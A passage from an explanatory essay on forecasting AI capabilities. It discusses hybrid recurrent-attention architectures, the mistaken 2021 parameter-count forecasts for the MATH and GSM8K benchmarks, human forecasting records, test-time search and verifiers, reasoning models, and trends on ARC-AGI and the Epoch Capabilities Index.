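| Average of 13 standard tests | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| Recall, no unrelated text | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
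| Recall, 500 unrelated tokens | at least 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Recall, 2,000 unrelated tokens | above 97% | 68.2% |
| Recall, 4,000 unrelated tokens | 94.6% | 50.2% |

Each layer of the linear models could store about a million numbers, far more than five names and years require. Allen-Zhu therefore concludes that these models learn recall slowly, and does not rule out that much longer training or better data would fix this. The standard tests did not reveal the weakness because they mostly measure knowledge stored in the parameters. A popular retrieval test did not reveal it either, and every model scored at least 99.4% with 500 tokens of text. That test places one odd sentence about a "magic number" in ordinary text, and a sentence that stands out is easier to keep in a fixed state than a birth year.

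### Differences that small experiments hid

Half of Allen-Zhu's models had Canon layers, which give each token direct access to a weighted mix of the three tokens before it and increase the parameter count by less than 0.2%. In earlier experiments on models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for academic research, the benefit of Canon layers was generally smaller than the variation between runs with different random seeds, as were most other differences between architectures.

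With at least ten times as many tokens, the benefit of Canon layers became clear. At every size, the worst transformer with Canon layers scored higher on the standard tests than the best one without them. At 8 billion parameters, transformers with Canon layers needed about 28% less training text to reach the same MMLU score. The larger experiments also used better text, so Allen-Zhu cannot tell whether the extra tokens or the better text made the benefit visible.

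Canon layers also changed the ranking of the linear models. Gated DeltaNet beat gated linear attention by up to 1.1 points without them, but the two were within 0.3 points of each other at every size once they were added. Much of Gated DeltaNet's apparent advantage may therefore have come from easier access to the last few words rather than from a more sophisticated memory.

Similar performance in small experiments is weak evidence that architecture doesn't matter. Tay and colleagues had already shown that rankings can change with size. Allen-Zhu's results show that a design's effect can also be too small to detect at the scale where a forecaster fits a trend, or absent from the benchmark the forecaster uses. A test can also be too hard to rank the designs. On a question that required combining two facts from a few short sentences, almost every model stayed near the 33% expected from guessing.

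Smaller experiments can also help. Allen-Zhu had predicted the benefit of Canon layers from models with under 100 million parameters, trained on artificial data that required particular skills. Each run cost between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as a large one.

Loss can also be a poor guide to capability, depending on the text used to measure it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that when Yandex's developers ranked models by their loss on text held back from the training collection, the ranking agreed with average benchmark scores only 42% of the time. Agreement was 87 to 94% on other texts, which the developers had chosen partly for their agreement with benchmarks.

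### Why hybrids keep some attention

The usual explanation for hybrids is that attention provides quality and recurrence saves money. Allen-Zhu instead suggests that the linear layers handle knowledge and nearby words, while attention retrieves information from further back. The 64 runs did not include hybrids, so they motivate this explanation but do not test it.

Merrill and colleagues tested the combination on small artificial programming tasks. A pure Gated DeltaNet model was good at following a variable through many updates but scored only 68% when it had to look up one entry in a list of 128. Transformers had the opposite strengths. A hybrid did both almost perfectly, and it also solved a task that required both skills at once, which the other two failed. To do this, the hybrid needed a modified version of Gated DeltaNet that the large Qwen and Kimi models do not use.

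Hybrids give up part of the memory saving. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) explains that only the full-attention layers need more memory as the text grows. With three recurrent layers per attention layer, memory for long texts falls by about 75%. Ring-2.5-1T, an example in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), has seven recurrent layers per attention layer and so needs about an eighth of the memory. Compressing the remaining keys and values brings the total saving to about 36-fold.

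The time savings with long contexts are also substantial. According to *Exact Linear Attention* (2026), the hybrid Kimi Linear takes 1.84 milliseconds per token with a context of a million tokens, compared with 11.48 for a model with full attention. But *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) points out that the remaining attention layers take up most of the time per token at long context.

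Several large open models now use this design. Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 contain Gated DeltaNet layers. Kimi K3 and Yandex's AliceAI-Foundation use three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each attention layer. This variant of Gated DeltaNet lets different parts of the table fade at different rates. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss save memory without recurrence by combining full attention with layers that cover only a window of recent tokens. Some development has also moved away from recurrence. MiniMax-Text-01 used linear attention in 2025, but *Prefill-as-a-Service* uses the later MiniMax-M2.5 as an example of a model without these memory savings.

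### Effect on the capability trend

The new recurrent layers have clearly changed the cost of long contexts. There is no comparable evidence that they have changed the capability trend.

The measured gains in training efficiency are small compared with ordinary progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, the twofold gain that Merrill and colleagues measured on MMLU equals less than five months of progress, and the 1.5-fold gain measured by loss equals less than three.

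Moonshot AI reports a larger improvement for Kimi K3: a 2.5-fold gain in compute efficiency, or about six months of progress (company statement in 华尔街见闻, *Kimi K3开放日*). The company credits several innovations together, so the contribution of the recurrent layers is unknown. At its launch in July 2026, Kimi K3 was behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of every other model in Moonshot's tests (杨, 2026, *月之暗面发布开源模型Kimi K3*).

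Yandex's developers measured the effects of architecture and data separately. They trained four versions of their model on 2 trillion tokens each, starting from the hybrid design of Qwen3-Next. Better data raised the average benchmark score from 63.0 to 67.0. Changes to the architecture, including the switch to Kimi Delta Attention, raised it to 68.6, and better training settings raised it to 69.1. Because the starting point was already a hybrid, the architecture gain comes from refining that design and doesn't show how much adopting recurrence helps.

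## Two mathematics forecasts stated in parameters

In 2021, two groups of researchers estimated how many parameters a language model would need to reach a target score in mathematics. One estimate was too high by a factor of about 10²⁴, the other by a factor of several million. A new architecture can't explain these errors, because the models that reached the targets were transformers, like those used to make the forecasts.

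### 10³⁵ parameters for competition problems

MATH is a collection of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, 5,000 of them reserved for testing. Each problem has a single final answer that a program can check. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 problems to several university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%.

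They then tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and two of GPT-3. The GPT-2 models first trained on about 5 million computer-generated exercises and 100,000 problems from the teaching site Khan Academy. All but two of the models were fine-tuned, or trained further, on the 7,500 practice problems in MATH. The other two only saw eight solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Parameters | Score on MATH |
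|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 6.9% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 5.6% |
| GPT-3, examples only | 13 billion | 3.0% |
| GPT-3, examples only | 175 billion | 5.2% |

The paper gives the figure of 10³⁵ without the calculation. The smallest and largest GPT-2 models are enough to reconstruct the straight line behind it:

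1. The score rises by 1.5 points while the parameter count grows 15-fold. Since log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18, that is about 1.3 points per tenfold increase.
2. Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or about 26 tenfold increases.
3. Starting from 1.5 billion parameters, 26 tenfold increases give 1.5 × 10³⁵.

Extending a line this far from a range of 1.5 points makes the forecast very sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the largest GPT-2 had answered about 25 more of the 5,000 questions correctly, raising its score by half a point, the forecast would have been 10²⁸ parameters, and a score half a point lower would have made it 10⁴⁹. Chance alone could easily shift the score by half a point.

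The GPT-3 results did not fit the line either. The line predicts about 9.5% for a model with 175 billion parameters, but GPT-3 scored 5.2% at that size, less than the smallest GPT-2. The comparison is unfair to GPT-3, which was not trained on the practice material and was not fine-tuned at that size. A line through the two GPT-3 models that were given only examples, without fine-tuning, would have produced a forecast of about 10²⁹ parameters.

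Much of the forecast's size comes from using a straight line. If scores instead follow an S-shaped curve like the one in the ECI formula, and capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of N, the same two GPT-2 scores give a forecast of about 10¹⁹ parameters, 16 orders of magnitude lower.

The paper also contained a hint that data might matter more than size. A GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters that had been trained on the practice material did about as well as a fine-tuned GPT-3 that was 130 times larger but had not been trained on it. Writing out a solution before answering, however, lowered the largest GPT-2's score from 6.9% to 5.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that an early mistake led to errors in the rest of the solution, and expected writing out solutions to help once models made fewer mistakes.

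### 10¹⁶ parameters for school arithmetic

GSM8K contains 8,500 much easier word problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A typical one asks how many cookies each of 16 people gets from four batches of two dozen. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on these problems and let the models use a calculator. Assuming that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of model size, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to score 80%, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3.

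Most of the scores appear only in graphs, but the text gives 20.6% for the model with 6 billion parameters. A straight line from there to 80% at 10¹⁶ parameters rises by about 9.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, more than seven times as steeply as the line for MATH. This forecast was also less sensitive than the MATH forecast to the choice of curve. An S-shaped curve through the line's values at 6 billion and 175 billion parameters reaches 80% at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ parameters, only a factor of four lower.

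Written working helped a great deal on GSM8K. The same 6-billion-parameter model scored only 5.2% when it had to answer immediately. GSM8K is easier than MATH, and the model was four times as large as the largest GPT-2, so it is unclear from the two papers which difference made written working useful.

Cobbe and colleagues presented their forecast as a reason to try something other than a larger model. Their alternative was a verifier, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. They trained it in three steps:

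1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, on the training problems for two passes through the data.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one by whether its final answer is right.
3. Train the verifier to predict these labels.

At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that gave one answer per problem. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the gain was about the same as from a 30-fold increase in model size. With a small training set, the verifier did not help.

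### How models reached the targets

A Google model called Minerva passed the MATH target in June 2022. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they made Minerva by training PaLM, an existing Google transformer, further on mathematical text. At test time, Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer counted as its answer. The version with 540 billion parameters scored 50.3%, and the version with 62 billion also passed the target, scoring 43.4%.

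The first system known to pass 80% on GSM8K also dates from June 2022. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) generated 100 solutions to each problem with OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and combined a vote with a verifier's ratings to score 82.3%. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, but even if the model had 10 trillion parameters, the forecast would have been a thousand times too high.

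Much smaller models followed. In *TinyGSM* (2023), Liu, Bubeck and colleagues reached 81.5% on GSM8K with a generator and a verifier of 1.3 billion parameters each. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 82.9% on MATH.

| Target and forecast | System | Parameters | Score | Forecast too high by |
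|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 40%: 10³⁵ | Minerva, 64 solutions (2022) | 540 billion | 50.3% | 10²³ |
| MATH, 40%: 10³⁵ | Minerva, 256 solutions (2022) | 62 billion | 43.4% | 10²⁴ |
| MATH, 40%: 10³⁵ | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (2025) | 1.5 billion | 82.9% | 10²⁶ |
| GSM8K, 80%: 10¹⁶ | ToRA-Code (2023) | 34 billion | 80.7% | 300,000 |
| GSM8K, 80%: 10¹⁶ | TinyGSM, 48 solutions (2023) | 2.6 billion | 81.5% | 4 million |

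The factors for MATH are rounded to the nearest power of ten. The TinyGSM row counts the parameters of both models. If it counted only the generator, the forecast would be nearly 8 million times too high.

The largest GPT-2 in the original MATH paper scored 6.9%. DeepSeek's model has as many parameters, so a forecast based only on parameter count would predict the same score for it.

### What had changed

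Minerva allows an unusually clean comparison, because Google also tested PaLM without the additional training. The same kind of straight line, drawn through each set of results in turn, gives very different forecasts for 40% on MATH:

| Models | Scores, smallest to largest | Parameters needed for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.4% to 6.9% | 10³⁵ |
| PaLM | 1.5% to 8.8% | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Minerva, one solution | 14.1% to 33.6% | 2 × 10¹² |
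| Minerva, most common answer | 25.4% to 50.3% | 4 × 10¹⁰ |

The last figure is an interpolation between the versions with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, because the larger one had already passed the target. The third is probably too high because the largest Minerva trained on only 26 billion tokens of the new material, while the 62-billion-parameter version trained on 109 billion, which would make the line too flat.

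Minerva has the same network as PaLM but was trained further on scientific and mathematical text. Lewkowycz and colleagues collected 38.5 billion tokens from scientific papers and from web pages containing formulas, using a process they wrote to preserve the mathematical notation that ordinary cleaning programs often strip out. At 540 billion parameters, training on this data raised the score by about 25 points, from 8.8% to 33.6%. Choosing the most common of 64 answers added about 17 more, bringing it to 50.3%. Minerva's prompt also included four worked solutions, and the model wrote out its own, but the published results do not isolate the effect of this.

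Memorisation probably explains little of the gain. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the mathematical web pages for 100 problems that Minerva had solved with high agreement between its answers, and found none of them. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems, which did not clearly lower the scores. In a manual check of 100 problems, about 8% of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. The evidence is weaker for later models, which may have trained on some MATH problems that are available online.

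The GSM8K result also breaks down into parts. Liu and colleagues started from Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters that scored 44.6%. They fine-tuned it on 12.3 million problems with solutions written as short Python programs. A computer ran the programs, so the model did not have to do the arithmetic. That raised the score to 68.2%, and a verifier choosing among 48 solutions added 13 points. The original line predicts about 14% for a model of this size.

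Repeated sampling can greatly improve accuracy even when the generator does not change. In tests by Li and colleagues, the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored 8.7% on GSM8K with its usual single answer and 30.9% when a verifier was used to choose among 100 solutions.

The small models got part of their ability from much larger ones. GPT-3.5, which scored 77.4% on GSM8K, wrote all of the TinyGSM problems for about $3,600. The verifier, which was trained on the original GSM8K problems, raised the small model's score above GPT-3.5's. DeepSeek trained its small model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. As with DistilBERT, the small model's size doesn't reflect what it took to train the larger one.

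Size still helps when the training method stays the same. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists scores for four models that learned from DeepSeek-R1, on a 500-problem subset of MATH. The scores rise from 83.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 92.8% at 7 billion and 94.3% at 32 billion, while DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 97.3%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that going beyond the current limits may still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

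### Were the forecasts wrong?

Both forecasts were conditional on existing methods. Cobbe and colleagues called their extrapolation naive and wrote their paper to show that a different method could do better. Hendrycks and colleagues called 10³⁵ parameters impractical and concluded that progress would need new algorithms. Neither group predicted that anyone would build a model of the extrapolated size, or that 40% or 80% accuracy was out of reach.

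PaLM's result partly supports this defence. The line through the GPT-2 models' scores predicts about 10% for a transformer with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM scored 8.8%. PaLM and the GPT-2 models were trained and tested differently, so the match is partly luck. But a much larger model trained mostly on general text still did very badly on these problems, as the MATH paper had warned.

The MATH paper was less accurate about what would be needed instead. It called for conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022), in *Minerva*, similarly recall a common belief that quantitative reasoning would require significant advances in architecture and training, or access to outside tools. The call for new algorithms was partly right, since voting and prompts with worked solutions were new methods. But the largest measured gain came from training on better mathematical text, and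 in the MATH paper's experiment, training on practice material had already helped as much as a 130-fold increase in model size.

People can also easily leave out the condition when they repeat the number. The 10³⁵ figure describes GPT-2 with more parameters and nothing else changed, and that claim is almost impossible to test. The figure was useless for estimating how far away the capability was. If the largest models had grown tenfold every year after GPT-3, they would have reached 10³⁵ parameters in about 2044, but Minerva passed the target in 2022.

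### The human forecasts of 2021

People who forecast the date of a result don't have to assume that methods stay the same. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create the MATH test, commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, to predict the best score on it. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt compares the predictions with the results. The score for January 2025 comes from Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus.

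| Forecast for | Predicted best score | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 94.8%, by January 2025 |

The forecasters badly underestimated progress, but they were much closer than the line. They expected 31% by June 2024 and 52% a year later, which implies 40% near the end of 2024, about two and a half years too late. Steinhardt thought even this pace seemed fast at the time.

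The first error depended on timing. Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast was due. The best published score until then was 6.9%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The best score on MATH jumped in a way that neither a trend in model size nor a smooth trend over time would have predicted.

Forecasting became easier once people knew the new methods worked. In July 2022, Steinhardt made a personal forecast for June 2023, and the result of 69.6% fell near the middle of his predicted range. Others adjusted too little. In a 2022 tournament, experts gave a 21.4% probability to the score models eventually reached on MATH, and superforecasters, people with a strong record on general questions, gave it 9.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. It also reports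 that across 38 questions, including many unrelated to AI, individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of the trend over time.

More recent forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems, was 40% by the end of 2025. The actual best score was 40.7%. When the participants made their forecasts, the record was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The survey's forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on a programming test.

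## Search and reasoning at test time

The models that reached the MATH and GSM8K targets did so partly by attempting each problem many times, which takes more computation but no extra parameters. Game-playing programs relied on test-time compute long before that. Since late 2024, developers have also trained language models to write long chains of reasoning before answering, and general capability has risen more than twice as fast as before.

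### Tree search in games

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains, the network looks at a position and produces an estimate of who will win and a probability for each possible move. The search uses these to build a tree of continuations:

1. From the current position, the program follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. A move is promising if its results so far are good, if the network gives it a high probability, or if the program has rarely tried it.
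2. The network evaluates the new position.
3. The program adds this evaluation to the average result of every move that led there.
4. After a set number of repetitions, the program plays the move it tried most often.

If the network rates a move highly but the move loses to a clever reply, the search will usually find the reply, and the move's average value drops. The network then trains on the moves the search chose, so it gradually learns to find some of them without searching.

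Search can make the same network much stronger. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program of this kind, an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost, so a 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the full program.

### Many attempts, one answer

A language model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. If each attempt is independent and has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

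1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, a hundred independent attempts will include at least one right answer about 99% of the time. The difficulty is identifying it. A program can check every attempt when the task is a formal proof or computer code with automatic tests. Other tasks need a vote among the attempts or a verifier to select an answer.

A vote picks the most common answer. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the vote is almost always right with enough attempts. But if 40% of attempts make the same mistake, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. The gains from voting therefore level off. Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, a lecture on reasoning models, points out that Minerva's gains from voting stopped before 100 attempts.

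A verifier can pick out a correct answer that the model rarely produces, but it can also rate wrong answers highly. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a verifier that rates each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They first trained it on existing human ratings of GPT-4's solutions, but with Google's PaLM 2, the model they studied, simply picking the highest-rated solution was enough to exploit the verifier's errors. They then trained a new verifier without human ratings. PaLM 2 completed the solution several times from each step, and they used the share of correct completions to estimate how good that step was.

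Such a verifier rates partial solutions in text, much as AlphaZero's evaluation rates board positions. A program can use these ratings to search a tree of partial solutions, generating several possible next steps and continuing only from the best-rated ones.

### Learning to reason at length

Reasoning models do much of this work within a single long answer. They try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. Developers teach them this mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from DeepSeek, learned as follows:

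1. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

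If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

A model can learn to reason without being shown how. Brown notes that R1-Zero's answers became longer during training as its accuracy rose. *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu's notes on Brown's talk, compares long chains of reasoning with voting among separate attempts. Each step in a chain can build on earlier ones, but the user has to wait for the steps to run in order. Separate attempts can run at the same time, but they may all repeat the same mistake.

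### A fixed number of steps per token

There is a theoretical reason why a larger network may not be able to replace written reasoning. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it performs 96 rounds of attention and processing for each token, however hard the question is. Making the layers wider adds parameters but not rounds.

A ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists a long series of swaps ("1 and 4, 2 and 5, ...") and asks where the ball ends up. The swaps can be followed one by one, but it is faster to combine them in pairs, round after round, as Mamba's parallel scan does with its updates. Finding only the final position this way takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the model's number of layers stays the same.

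The cups are a simple finite-state machine, a system with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer that answers immediately cannot simulate every such machine on inputs of any length, even with ideal parameters.

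Writing out intermediate steps removes the obstacle, because the model can record the ball's position after every swap and work out each new position from only the previous one and the next swap. This text serves as a recurrent state, which a transformer otherwise lacks.

The table shows what Merrill, Sabharwal and earlier researchers proved about transformers that write different numbers of steps for an input of length n. Some entries depend on similar conjectures or a slightly modified transformer.

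| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, including the cups |
| About n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

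*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of chain-of-thought steps allows a transformer to solve additional problems. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on the number of steps can carry out any computation that a computer can.

These results concern what some choice of parameters could compute on very long inputs. They don't show that training will find those parameters, or that current models fail on short problems because they have too few layers. In principle, 96 layers are more than enough for a million swaps, but real models do struggle with chains of operations. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites tests of Codex, an OpenAI programming model from 2021, in which each additional operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate,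 five more operations would cut it by a factor of 30 to 240.

### How much training can test-time compute replace?

When Noam Brown was building poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University, research groups competed mainly by making their models larger. In 2015, the university's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds (forced bets) per 100 hands. In 2017, its successor, Libratus, which searched for better strategies during play, won by 14.7. Brown later said that letting a program search for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

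That number is very rough. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview with Brown, gives an equivalent of 1,000 to 10,000 times the size. Poker may also be an unusually favourable case for search, because a program that searches has to work out only the situation in front of it instead of preparing for every possible hand.

Jones (2021) measured the exchange rate more carefully in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Hex is a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained many AlphaZero-style networks and let them search trees of 1 to 512 positions before each move. On a 9 × 9 board, the results followed

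log₁₀(test-time compute) = −1.2 × log₁₀(training compute) + 0.004 × Elo + 29.

Elo is measured relative to perfect play, which scores 0, so weaker players have negative scores. Ten times as much training compute reduces the test-time compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16. This trade-off holds until the search is down to a single position. Gaining 250 Elo points takes either ten times as much search with the same network or about seven times as much training compute with the same amount of search.

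By this formula, going from 1 position to 512 raises the same network's rating by almost 700 Elo points, although the gains level off at both ends of the range. A forecast based on parameter count would not include any of these gains.

Language models follow a less regular pattern. Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once. To make the comparison fair, they allowed the smaller model to spend everything it had saved. If a model has N parameters, trains on D tokens and later writes W tokens, it uses 6ND + 2NW operations. A model M times larger uses M times as many, so the smaller one can match the total by multiplying its test-time compute by

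M + 3(D / W)(M − 1).

The result depends heavily on how much the developers expect to use the model. With M = 14, the formula gives these budgets:

| Tokens written, relative to training tokens | Test-time compute allowed for the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

For easy and medium problems, or when the model generated relatively few tokens over its lifetime, the smaller model with extra attempts usually did better than the larger one. On the hardest problems, extra test-time compute hardly helped, and the larger model was a better use of compute. The larger model could presumably have improved with more attempts too, so the experiment compares ways to allocate a fixed amount of compute and doesn't show the best each model can do.

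In a later and more dramatic example, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of competition math problems after the researchers tuned the search to the model and the problems' difficulty. The parameter counts exclude the verifier. Extra attempts are also especially useful in mathematics.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that, for language models in general, ten times as much test-time compute is often worth 3 to 10 times as much pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. But this estimate draws partly on Jones's work, so it is not independent of Jones's results.

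Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used published results from recent models to compare how many tokens they needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the ratio of the two token counts is about 14. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, because models with less training compute tend to have fewer parameters, so they use less compute per token. If they were about a third of the size of the other models, the compute ratio would be between 4 and 5.

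In the same data, scores levelled off once models had used enough tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. The amount of test-time compute needed to match a given increase in training compute also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. On a scientific programming test, each additional token raised the larger model's score five times as much as the smaller one's. On a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more.

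### ARC-AGI

The change is clearest on ARC-AGI, a test on which larger models had made almost no progress. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019. Each puzzle in the test shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need little knowledge, but each has a different rule.

GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, scored about 10%. Extrapolating from these results would have suggested that scoring 80% required a model far larger than anyone could build.

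In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark with six attempts per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%. Part of this performance came from training, since OpenAI had included most of the public practice puzzles in the preview model's training data. The version of o3 released four months later scored 53% at its medium setting, still five times GPT-4.5's score.

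ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, came out in March 2025, and models without reasoning scored about 1% or less on it. In February 2026, Google's reasoning system Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 96% on the original.

### A steeper trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows a similar break, and because it combines many tests, it is less likely to reflect a special case than progress on one kind of puzzle. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record scores of models without reasoning and another to those of models with it. Records for models without reasoning rose by about 6 points per year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Records for reasoning models rose by 14 points per year from September 2024 to June 2026.

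When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the older one. Extending the older line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5. On the older trend, that score would have come about three years later.

The two lines don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also reflects better data, larger budgets and anything else that changed after early 2025. Comparing pairs of models with the same network isolates the effect better.

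| Without long reasoning | ECI | With long reasoning | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |

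In the first three pairs, the parameter count is the same and the gain is about as large as a year of progress on the older trend. Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and that model's gain is well within the margin of error.

These gains come from differences in each reasoning model's training as well as from longer thinking, and none comes from a new architecture in the narrow sense. In March 2025, DeepSeek released an update of V3 that used reinforcement-learning techniques from R1 but did not write long chains of reasoning. It scored 137.1, 60% of the way from the original V3 to R1. Much of what R1 had learned was therefore useful even in short answers, although the update may have included other improvements. Epoch AI notes that too little public data exists on the compute used for this kind of training to measure how efficient it is.

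The pairs explain the jump between the two lines better than they explain the steeper slope. A constant advantage of about 6 points would raise the line without making it steeper, and the difference between the paired models did not grow during 2025. But the ordinary versions may also have benefited from reasoning research, as V3 did, which would make the differences look smaller. The gap may have been larger in 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, 15 points more than its fast version, GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI hasn't said whether the two have the same network.

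### GPT-4.5 and o1

OpenAI tried to make progress with GPT-4.5 by pretraining a much larger model. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, below the 142.7 scored by o1, a reasoning model released ten weeks earlier.

Many people saw GPT-4.5 as a disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the AI news site Transformer, believes OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. But on the ECI, GPT-4.5 was 8 points ahead of the latest GPT-4o and 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning. Making the model larger had worked about as well as that trend predicted, but the result looked poor because another method had produced more progress in the meantime.

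OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate, and it scored 150. Previously, each new GPT had used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Continuing that pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, which, according to Transformer, would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

### Is reasoning a one-time gain?

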